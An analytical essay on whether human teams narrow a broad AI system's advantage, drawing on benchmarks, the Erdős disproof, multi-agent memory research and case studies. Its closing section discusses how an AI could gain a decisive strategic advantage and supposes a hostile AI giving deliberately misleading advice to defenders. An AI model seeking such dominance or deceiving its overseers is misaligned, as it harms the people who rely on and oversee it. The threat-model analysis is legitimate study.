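*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the reversal curse to the left-to-right order in which language models learn text, rather than to a failure to understand what the reverse of a relation means. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in each direction. Well-known facts probably appear online in both orders, so the curse should matter most for obscure facts, which are often the ones people need a specialist for. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still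 counts the reversal curse and the failure to combine known facts among these models' fundamental weaknesses.

### Scores for breadth and for combination

An exam in many subjects mainly measures breadth. Experts in dozens of fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, but most of the questions require knowledge of only one field. A high score is strong evidence that a model has broad knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it can combine distant parts of that knowledge.

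An AI system can know many facts and still be poor at combining them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with up to eight billion weights. Two designs of the largest size scored 60.6% and 62.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25%. Allen-Zhu also gave the models a task that looks much easier. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, and three more each state that another person was born in the same year as one of them. For example, if Ben was born in 1962 and Dee was born in the same year as Ben, the model has to work out when Dee was born.

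No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, even though all the facts were in the text it was given. The best of the larger models got about half right, but lost most of this advantage when the researcher added 500 tokens (fragments of words) of background text. However, these were small models that had not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Allen-Zhu advises including reasoning examples much earlier in training.

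Leading models do far better. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions that require a chain of facts. The model got 86.9% right with three links, 85.2% with four and 82.2% with five, so each extra link reduced its correct answers by about 2.7% on average. A much smaller model trained specifically for neuroscience scored 90.7%, 89.9% and 88.0%.

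The specialist's lead suggests that a model with broader knowledge isn't necessarily better at combining it. But the comparison favoured the specialist, because nobody had adapted Gemini to neuroscience, and the questions came from a single textbook whose facts were also used to train the specialist. The chains also stayed within neuroscience, so they don't test how well either model connects one field to another.

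### A geometry problem and an answer from number theory

The best evidence that a model can combine knowledge from distant fields comes from mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

His own best arrangement was a square grid with carefully chosen spacing. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance one. With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36. The number keeps rising in larger and finer grids, but extremely slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In mathematical terms, he thought the number of pairs could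 grow no faster than

n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This sounds tiny, but it never shrinks, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

The grid has so many unit distances because of the arithmetic of numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced these numbers with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, in which many more steps have length one. It also used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

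Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the proof's crucial ideas to earlier work by number theorists, and notes that others had used similar number systems to pack spheres and design codes. The new idea was to let the systems grow without limit and apply them to this problem. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to search for a counterexample. The model's written reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", so the model combined number theory and geometry in a long written argument rather than in a single silent step.

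This result is well verified. Besides the nine mathematicians' version, *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) cites a formal version of the disproof by the company Logical Intelligence, dated eight days after OpenAI's announcement.

Other claims need more care. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems. Finding them was useful, but the model had not produced new solutions.

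By August 2026, OpenAI had announced ten results from its Astra model, with proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Bloom called them "big news" and rated them above the unit-distance result. But none had been peer reviewed by then, and a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems but didn't say how many. That number matters because ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a very different ability from ten in 2,000.

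A test with a fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems and allowed each system $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, but that count includes solutions found without AI. The 3% score also measures much more than the ability to combine knowledge, because a hard problem may need a long calculation within one field and no link to another.

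### Why so few connections come unprompted

In early 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised most of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes him as saying that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure.

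One answer is that nobody had asked the models. Thomas Wolf argues that exams for AI reward correct answers to questions people have already asked, while scientific breakthroughs come from asking new questions and doubting accepted ideas.

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, proposes two other causes. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can't learn from its own work. It also does nothing between requests, whereas a person's mind keeps wandering and sometimes finds a connection by chance. Gwern suggests having a model repeatedly pick two stored ideas at random and look for a connection, while a second model discards the uninteresting results. The rest would be added to the store, where they could be combined with other ideas.

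Checking every pair of facts for connections would be expensive. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, so checking each pair once at a tenth of a cent would cost $500 million, and nearly all of the pairs would be useless. Sean Goedecke, who tried to build such a loop, found that simply giving a model two random ideas and asking for connections worked poorly.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the obstacle is deeper. He thinks models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation when data are scarce, as Einstein did with general relativity.

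The unit-distance proof clearly contradicts the claim that models can't make important new connections between fields, since nobody told the model to try number theory. But OpenAI gave it the problem as part of a test on a collection of Erdős problems, so the proof doesn't show that a model would notice an important question by itself. It also doesn't refute Zahavy, because a mathematical counterexample is not a theory of the physical world. Patel's medical example would be harder in another way, because doctors have to try a cure on patients to confirm it, whereas a model can check a proof by reasoning.

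### What copies of a model share

Developers often run many copies of a model, or several different models, at once and have them exchange messages. Splitting up the work lets the models do several parts at the same time and keeps each model's working text short. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how models do worse when developers crowd that text with instructions, tool descriptions and past messages, even if everything fits.

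Copies of one model have the same weights, so they start with the same general knowledge. Each therefore has a rough directory of what the others know. If one copy can explain how a diuretic works, it can expect that the others can too, without asking them.

The copies don't share their context, meaning the text each is working from and what each has just found out. If one copy reads a patient's blood tests and another reads her list of drugs, neither can work out from its weights what the other has read. They have to find out which copy has the information and pass it on, much as hospital staff do. Three copies that each read a third of her file could therefore face a hidden profile, even though all three have the same medical training. They might discuss the facts about heart failure that they all know and never mention the ibuprofen that only one of them has seen. If the agents are different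 models, they can't rely on having the same general knowledge either.

Identical training also makes a vote among copies less useful, because voting helps only when the voters make different mistakes. If three copies are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time.

### Groups of agents on a fixed budget

A group of agents usually does more computing than one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same computing budget. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes a large controlled study by Kim and others (2025), which found that adding agents on a fixed budget can make results worse. The agents spend effort on coordination, compete to use the same tools and pass on one another's errors. According to the same review, Xu and others (2026) argued that when the agents in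 a group are identical, a single agent can often play all their parts in turn, which removes much or all of the group's apparent advantage.

When agents exchange messages, the amount they have to read grows quickly. If each of ten agents writes 1,000 words and reads what the other nine have written, the group reads 90,000 words in every round. If all ten instead read one shared summary of 1,000 words, the total falls to 10,000, though the summary may leave out a fact that matters. Shang and colleagues built such a summary, which they call a transactive memory system. It records what the agents agree on, what is still open and who seems to be expert in what. Their groups gained mainly on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. On simple tasks, such as following instructions, the burden of coordination outweighed the benefit.

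Wu and colleagues came closer to Wegner's idea of a directory. Their system assigns work using a stored profile of each agent's specialties, success at different kinds of task and history of working with the others. It also stores past tasks and the methods that worked. On coding, research and database tasks, it did better than the baseline with every model they tried. Because the system combines three kinds of memory, the gain doesn't measure the value of the directory alone.

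Larger groups didn't always do better over a long series of tasks, and a smaller group with a better memory could beat a larger one. Wu and colleagues report that their system cut the amount of text processed by 19.4% to 171.7% compared with other memory designs. An amount of text can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that the other designs processed that much more text, which would make the savings about 16% to 63%.

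*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026; not the same Kim as in the 2025 study) uses the term differently. More than 30 agents added records of their successful work to a shared store that other agents could search. For example, an agent that has to cancel an order on a shopping site might find the clicks another agent used there. Agents with access to the store completed more tasks in fewer steps, and both weaker and stronger agents benefited. The test tasks were new but could involve the same websites or similar room layouts as the stored ones, so the results are limited evidence about unfamiliar work.

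This store resembles a ship's log more than a couple's memory. An agent that searches it finds the knowledge itself and doesn't have to know whom to ask or wait for a reply. The system that ranks the records does resemble a directory in one way, because it can learn which agents' work is reliable. The store also means that each new copy of a model doesn't have to rediscover what earlier copies worked out.

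Written records also helped a group of agents work on the unit-distance problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that worked on the problem for 15 rounds and kept partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round for the next. Its developers say that the system independently arrived at the central idea of OpenAI's proof and produced a 22-page draft. They ran it after OpenAI's result was public, so they already knew that the conjecture was false. OpenAI's model had produced the original proof in a single attempt, without a system of agents. The two efforts used different models, so comparing them doesn't show whether Gemini needed the group.

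## Whether good teams narrow the advantage of a broad AI system

An AI system that can apply number theory to a geometry problem has a clear advantage over a geometer who knows no number theory, but a smaller one over a geometer who shares an office with a number theorist. How much smaller depends on the work. The difference is not the same for landing an airliner, designing a product across a company's departments, and connecting two bodies of medical research that nobody had thought to read together.

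The table shows how a good human team changes the lead that a broad AI system would have over one specialist. "Narrows" means the team removes much of that lead, "stays" means it removes little, and "reverses" means the team comes out ahead. The entries are judgements, because no experiment has compared a team with an AI system on every step of any of these tasks.

| | Landing an airliner | Designing a product | Connecting two literatures |
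|---|---|---|---|
| Holding knowledge | Narrows | Reverses for the company's own facts | Narrows |
| Locating it | Narrows | Narrows | Stays |
| Transferring it | Narrows | Narrows in part | Narrows |
| Combining it | Narrows | Narrows in part | Narrows |
| Speed | Narrows | Narrows in part | Stays |

### Practised work with good instruments

On an ordinary landing approach, two pilots know everything they need to, and their reference cards and the markers on their airspeed indicators show each number to the pilot who will use it. A broad AI system's additional knowledge of pharmacology or contract law would not help it land the plane. Automatic landing systems have landed airliners in fog since the 1960s without any such broad knowledge.

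A computer may still react faster. If a pilot calls out a low speed two seconds late, an aircraft flying at 128 knots has travelled about another 430 feet along the approach. But a narrow system has this advantage in speed and attention as much as a broad one.

An AI system's breadth starts to matter when something happens that the crew's cards don't cover, such as a passenger collapsing or fumes the crew can't identify. Airlines prepare for some of these events by paying for doctors on the ground, so the crew knows whom to ask but still has to describe the symptoms by radio. A broad system on board could make the call unnecessary. It might also notice that the weight used for the landing speeds made no sense given the number of passengers and the fuel left. Pilots can't discover that error by comparing copies of the same number. The team performs nearly as well as the AI system only on landings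 that somebody planned for, but nearly all landings are of that kind.

### Specialists who know whom to ask

Suppose a company wants a washing capsule that dissolves in cold water. A chemist knows which films dissolve, an engineer knows how fast the packing line can run before the film tears, and a salesperson knows what shops will pay. A broad AI system has probably been trained on more chemistry and marketing than any of them has studied. But nobody has published how this company's packing line behaves in a humid August, so the team has the advantage on such facts until someone gives the system that information.

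Locating the knowledge is easy because the chemist knows to ask the engineer, but transferring it is harder in a large company. *The UFAI among us*, an online post that compares corporations to AI systems built out of people, describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at adding up small correlations. If three call-centre workers each hear one complaint about sticky capsules, each may dismiss it, although the three complaints together would be a warning.

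If the chemist has twelve questions for other departments, each depending on the previous answer, and every reply takes a working day, she will wait twelve working days. If everyone sits in one room and a reply takes five minutes, she will wait an hour. An AI system that answered in ten seconds would take two minutes. Sharing a room removes nearly all the delay, but the AI system would still be 30 times as fast.

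*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports the best experiment on this kind of work. In one-day workshops, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist, and with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Expert judges then rated the proposals.

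| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| A pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 64% of those who worked alone without it. People with AI also took about 16% less time if they worked alone and 13% less if they worked in pairs.

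Pairs with AI gained 0.39 standard deviations. They might have gained about 0.61 (0.24 + 0.37) if a colleague and the AI assistant had each contributed something different, so the assistant seems to have supplied much of what a colleague would have. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, which suggests that the second person still helped with the best work.

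Without the AI assistant, research specialists tended to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones, but with it, both produced a balanced mix. One person using the assistant could therefore produce a mix of ideas that companies usually get by having two departments talk to each other.

But the researchers had put the pairs together for the day, so we can infer little from the result about colleagues who have spent years learning what each other knows. The judges also rated written proposals, which were longer when people had used AI, and nobody had to make the product. The study is therefore strong evidence about ideas on paper, but only weak evidence about whether the products would work in use.

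### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The chemist and the pilots know what they need to find out. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a medical question that apparently nobody had asked, although researchers had already published the material needed to answer it.

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten, and the skin turns white and numb. By the mid-1980s, one set of papers had reported that many patients had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped too readily. Another set had reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and blood vessels less prone to tighten. Swanson found that the two sets had almost no papers in common and rarely cited each other. In 1986 he combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such unnoticed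 connections between published findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a double-blind trial of 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The trial was too small to settle how well the treatment works, but it showed that Swanson's idea was worth testing.

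Of the four steps, only locating had failed. Libraries held both sets of papers, any specialist could have read them, and the inference was short. Even a perfect directory would not have helped. A Raynaud's specialist might have known which colleague studied fish oil, but she had no reason to call him. People can use a directory only once they have a question, and hers would have listed his subject without showing that it might help her patients.

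Nor can a team easily solve this by having everyone talk to everyone. If medicine had 1,000 specialties, a directory would need 1,000 entries, but there would be

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

possible pairs of specialties. A one-hour meeting for each pair would take about a million hours of specialists' time, or 500 years of full-time work, and they would have to meet again as new papers came out. If an AI system could compare two specialties for a dollar, the same search would cost about $500,000.

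The AI system can quickly check pairs of ideas for connections, which gives it an advantage here, but it won't necessarily do so unless told to. Goedecke also found that giving a model random pairs of ideas produced little of value. If only 1% of the pairs yielded a plausible but false lead, doctors would have 5,000 to rule out, and each trial takes months. A fast search would mostly shift the delay from noticing connections to testing them.

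Asking a current model to rediscover the fish oil link would prove nothing, because its training text almost certainly includes discussions of Swanson's paper. A fair test would use either a model trained only on text from before 1986 or a connection that researchers confirmed after the current model's training ended.

Swanson needed neither a team nor a language model. He and Neil Smalheiser later built a program called Arrowsmith, which takes two sets of papers and lists the terms they share. A hospital or a company could similarly pay someone to look for questions that fall between its departments, and give that person tools to help. This would narrow the AI's advantage somewhat, but few teams have such a person.

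### Intelligence in tools and institutions

Swanson's discovery depended on libraries, indexes and years of other people's experiments. François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, thinks nearly all human intelligence depends on outside resources like these. In a 2017 essay, he argued that an AI system could not improve itself fast enough to suddenly leave humanity behind. "Our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves," he wrote, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

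Chollet pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges, and would have achieved little by modern standards. On this view, an AI system should be compared with a whole civilisation, including its books, computers and scientific methods. He also thought that communication limits any large system, because smarter parts are harder to coordinate.

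*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case on a smaller scale. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and argues that the whole has preferences and a great deal of power to pursue them.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, adds an argument about control. It divides "intelligence" into capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their view, people and organisations will mostly keep control, and people's work will increasingly consist of directing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. By that standard, the Procter & Gamble result is about what people can do with a new tool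 rather than how they compare with a competitor.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that people will be slow to adopt AI where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, especially teams with simple automated tools. If AI systems did beat such teams, AI would have kept its advantage over people on work that seems to suit teams well, since forecasters can average their independent estimates.

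This side is right that comparing a language model with a doctor who has no colleagues, textbooks or computer would be misleading. But Chollet's argument shows only that people depend on a larger system, not that the system works well. For example, the facts about fish oil were available for years before anyone put them together.

### Why a company is a poor stand-in for superintelligence

In his reply to Chollet, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why people's dependence on outside tools should slow down an AI system that has a constant, fast connection to its own tools. He also argued that Chollet's point about coordination would equally imply that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees.

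Yudkowsky's main evidence about teams was a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong young players. Yudkowsky concluded that "humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently", partly because speech carries so little information from one brain to another.

Kasparov's win over the crowd is weaker evidence about good teams than it looks. The crowd chose its moves by voting, and most of its members were far weaker players than its best, so it was nothing like a practised crew. The game still lasted 62 moves, and Kasparov said he had put more effort into it than into any other. It shows that a large group with a crude way of combining its knowledge can lose to one excellent player.

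Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, also by Yudkowsky, distinguishes more carefully between work that a group can divide and work that it can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides into thousands of parts that people can do at the same time. A company the size of Microsoft that set out to play the board game Go in 2010 could have found its best player, but would not have played much better than that person. People's thinking speeds don't add up when they work together either. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies often seem to choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would.

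If he is right, good teamwork narrows the AI's advantage on work that people can divide, but does little for a long chain of thought that one mind has to follow. This distinction is useful but has exceptions. Laughlin's code-breaking groups did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, even though each trial built on the last. The ranking of business strategy beside Go is an impression unsupported by data.

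Patel puts more weight on what digital workers could do together than on how clever each one is. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines firms staffed entirely by AI systems that can do any job a person can. Such a firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together. If training one system in kidney medicine cost $10 million and the firm ran 10,000 copies, the training cost per copy would be $1,000. A health service that wants 10,000 human kidney specialists has to train 10,000 people, and some of what they learn will be useful only in the hospital where they learned it.

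Copies of the AI could also send what they learn to a central system, and Patel thinks this would nearly end miscommunication. A central AI could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas human managers see only filtered reports. This would remove much of the work of finding and transferring knowledge, and it is the strongest argument that a broad AI would keep its advantage over good teams.

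Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes such firms. He also gives reasons to expect limits. A firm that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want, so it would still need market feedback on whether its plans are working. In a footnote, he suggests that having to put things into a limited number of words may be useful because it forces the sender to work out what matters. Transferring everything perfectly might make the important part harder to find.

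### Teams of copies

Patel's firm suggests that better teamwork may not keep people level with AI, because a developer can try to give a group of AI agents whatever makes a human team good. The agents can have roles, checklists, a shared log and one member who keeps track of who knows what. In a related point, Yudkowsky writes that it matters little whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, if it behaves coherently from the outside.

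The reply works for speed and numbers, but much less well for breadth. In the charity example, colleagues and a good directory more than doubled the number of facts one member could use. An AI system that already holds all those facts gains nothing from a directory of them. Organisation helps most where knowledge is divided among members, and copies of one model start with mostly the same knowledge.

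That could change if developers made the copies differ more. Patel expects copies to share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take up little of a model, but to specialise in skills, which take up more. Specialised copies would have to find one another and combine their work, and they would face some of the same coordination problems as people. The studies in which extra agents made results worse, with total computing held fixed, suggest that these problems already occur, though they may lessen as developers get better at organising agents.

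### When an AI system joins the team

People can also use an AI system's breadth, as they did at Procter & Gamble. Early evidence suggests that how much they benefit depends heavily on the team. In 2023, Nadine Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive care doctors and nurses who treated simulated patients and could consult an AI agent. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), teams that drew on the agent's knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already among the better-performing teams.

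Good teams may know what to ask the AI agent and how far to trust its answer. But this was an observational study, so a team may have consulted the agent more productively and treated the patient well because it was already thinking well. Either way, the finding gives little reason to expect that adding an AI agent will fix a bad team.

Rubin (2025) notes in *Teamwork makes the dream work* that it is also unclear whether people and AI systems can form a transactive memory system. In *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) say they think this is possible. They studied MobileCoach, a platform whose conversational agents work with patients and health professionals to change people's habits. People treated an agent as part of the team's memory if it was good enough to handle a task as difficult as the one they had. Otherwise they used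 it as an external store, like a filing cabinet. The evidence comes from a single platform, which the researchers chose because it was a promising case.

In a more recent study, *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used AI for tasks such as writing, programming and looking things up. The interviewees had a fair idea of what the AI was good at, but felt that it knew little about them. It could pick up their background during a conversation but lost it when they began a new one, which one interviewee compared to a restart. Colleagues remembered what the interviewees knew and sometimes came to them with questions, whereas the AI only reacted to what they gave it.

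This matters for the same reason as Swanson's case. Like a directory, an assistant that waits for questions is limited by what people think to ask, however much it knows. If a junior doctor asks it for a safe dose and never mentions the patient's sore knee, its knowledge of ibuprofen will help only if it asks about painkillers.

The interviewees also checked the AI's work in a way they didn't check their colleagues'. One said she assumed that whatever her supervisor told her was right. Checking uses up some of the time the AI saves, though it may also catch errors that people would miss if they trusted a supervisor. Meske and colleagues relied on a small number of regular users' accounts of their own work, and their study doesn't show that forgetting is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues' system for AI agents already keeps a lasting profile of what each agent does well, and a developer could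 store similar profiles of people.

Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye about their use of AI for academic work. Students with more practical experience of AI were more likely to report thinking critically about its output, but only because they tended to divide the work with it and rework what it produced. Critical thinking was almost unrelated to how credible students found the AI (a correlation of .03).

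These links are weak. The strongest correlation, for dividing and coordinating the work, was .17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The survey also measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about the students' own behaviour. The results are consistent with the idea that how people use an AI system matters more than how much they use it, but they can't show that teaching students to divide the work would make them think better.

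### Who gains the breadth

If one person with AI can do about as well as a pair without it, people who had the fewest colleagues to ask gain the most breadth from AI. A large team has less to gain and may lose. Meske and colleagues cite 2021 research by Andreas Fügener and others, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them, so that small groups benefited but larger ones could end up worse off.

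A team can narrow an AI system's advantage by taking a simple vote. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the AI system is right 80% of the time.

| Who decides | Without AI | If everyone follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 80% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 80% |

One person gains ten points, but the group of five loses nearly four because it has replaced five different sets of mistakes with one. The group would do better if the AI replaced one member and the other four still judged for themselves. If the AI's errors were also independent of theirs, the majority would be right 86.3% of the time. A team can help its members judge for themselves by having them write down their answers before anyone consults the AI.

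The same loss of variety can affect rival teams. Akgun and Toker describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI made individual writers more creative but made their stories more alike. If every company can buy the same AI system, none gains an advantage over the others from the system's breadth, and knowledge that outsiders can't buy sets a company apart. Patel similarly expects that in the automated firms he imagines, a company's own data would become more valuable as skilled labour became easy to copy.

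A team that can draw on an AI system's broad knowledge still doesn't work as fast as the AI. Suppose a team takes 100 minutes to make a decision, spending 90 on finding and sharing information and 10 on checking the result. If AI cuts the 90 minutes to one, the team finishes in 11 minutes, about nine times as fast as before. An AI system that acted without the check would finish in one minute. The team could therefore gain most of the knowledge and still take 11 times as long as the AI, and a team with fast competitors would be under pressure to drop the check.

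### What a narrower gap means for a decisive strategic advantage

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI system would need to be able to dominate the world, which is far harder than giving better advice than a hospital. If good teams can match most of its breadth, knowing many subjects is unlikely to be enough, because its opponents could also bring together chemists, engineers and lawyers, with AI systems of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, it may need a factory, a permit or the result of a slow experiment.

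However, breadth is only one way an AI system might gain an advantage. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* also lists faster thinking, copies that cooperate perfectly, and a breakthrough in a single field, such as designing new proteins. Better teamwork would do little to offset any of these. If a developer were two months ahead of its nearest rival and its AI system could think 100 times as fast as people, the system could do nearly 17 years' worth of human thinking in that time, though not 17 years' worth of experiments. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers.

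The comparison with good teams may also overstate how well defenders would do. Governments and companies facing a hostile AI system would not start as one well-practised team. A bank might notice odd transfers, a laboratory an unusual order and a power company an unexplained rise in demand. Each would have one piece of the evidence and no obvious reason to contact the others. Their situation is closer to Swanson's two literatures than to a cockpit, and teams narrow the AI's advantage least on this kind of task.

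Defenders who rely on an AI system for breadth have a further problem if that system is the one they need to stop, or a copy of it. Its advice might be wrong on exactly the questions that matter, and asking more copies would not reveal the error. The defenders would need some specialists, or a separately trained model, whose knowledge did not come from that system.
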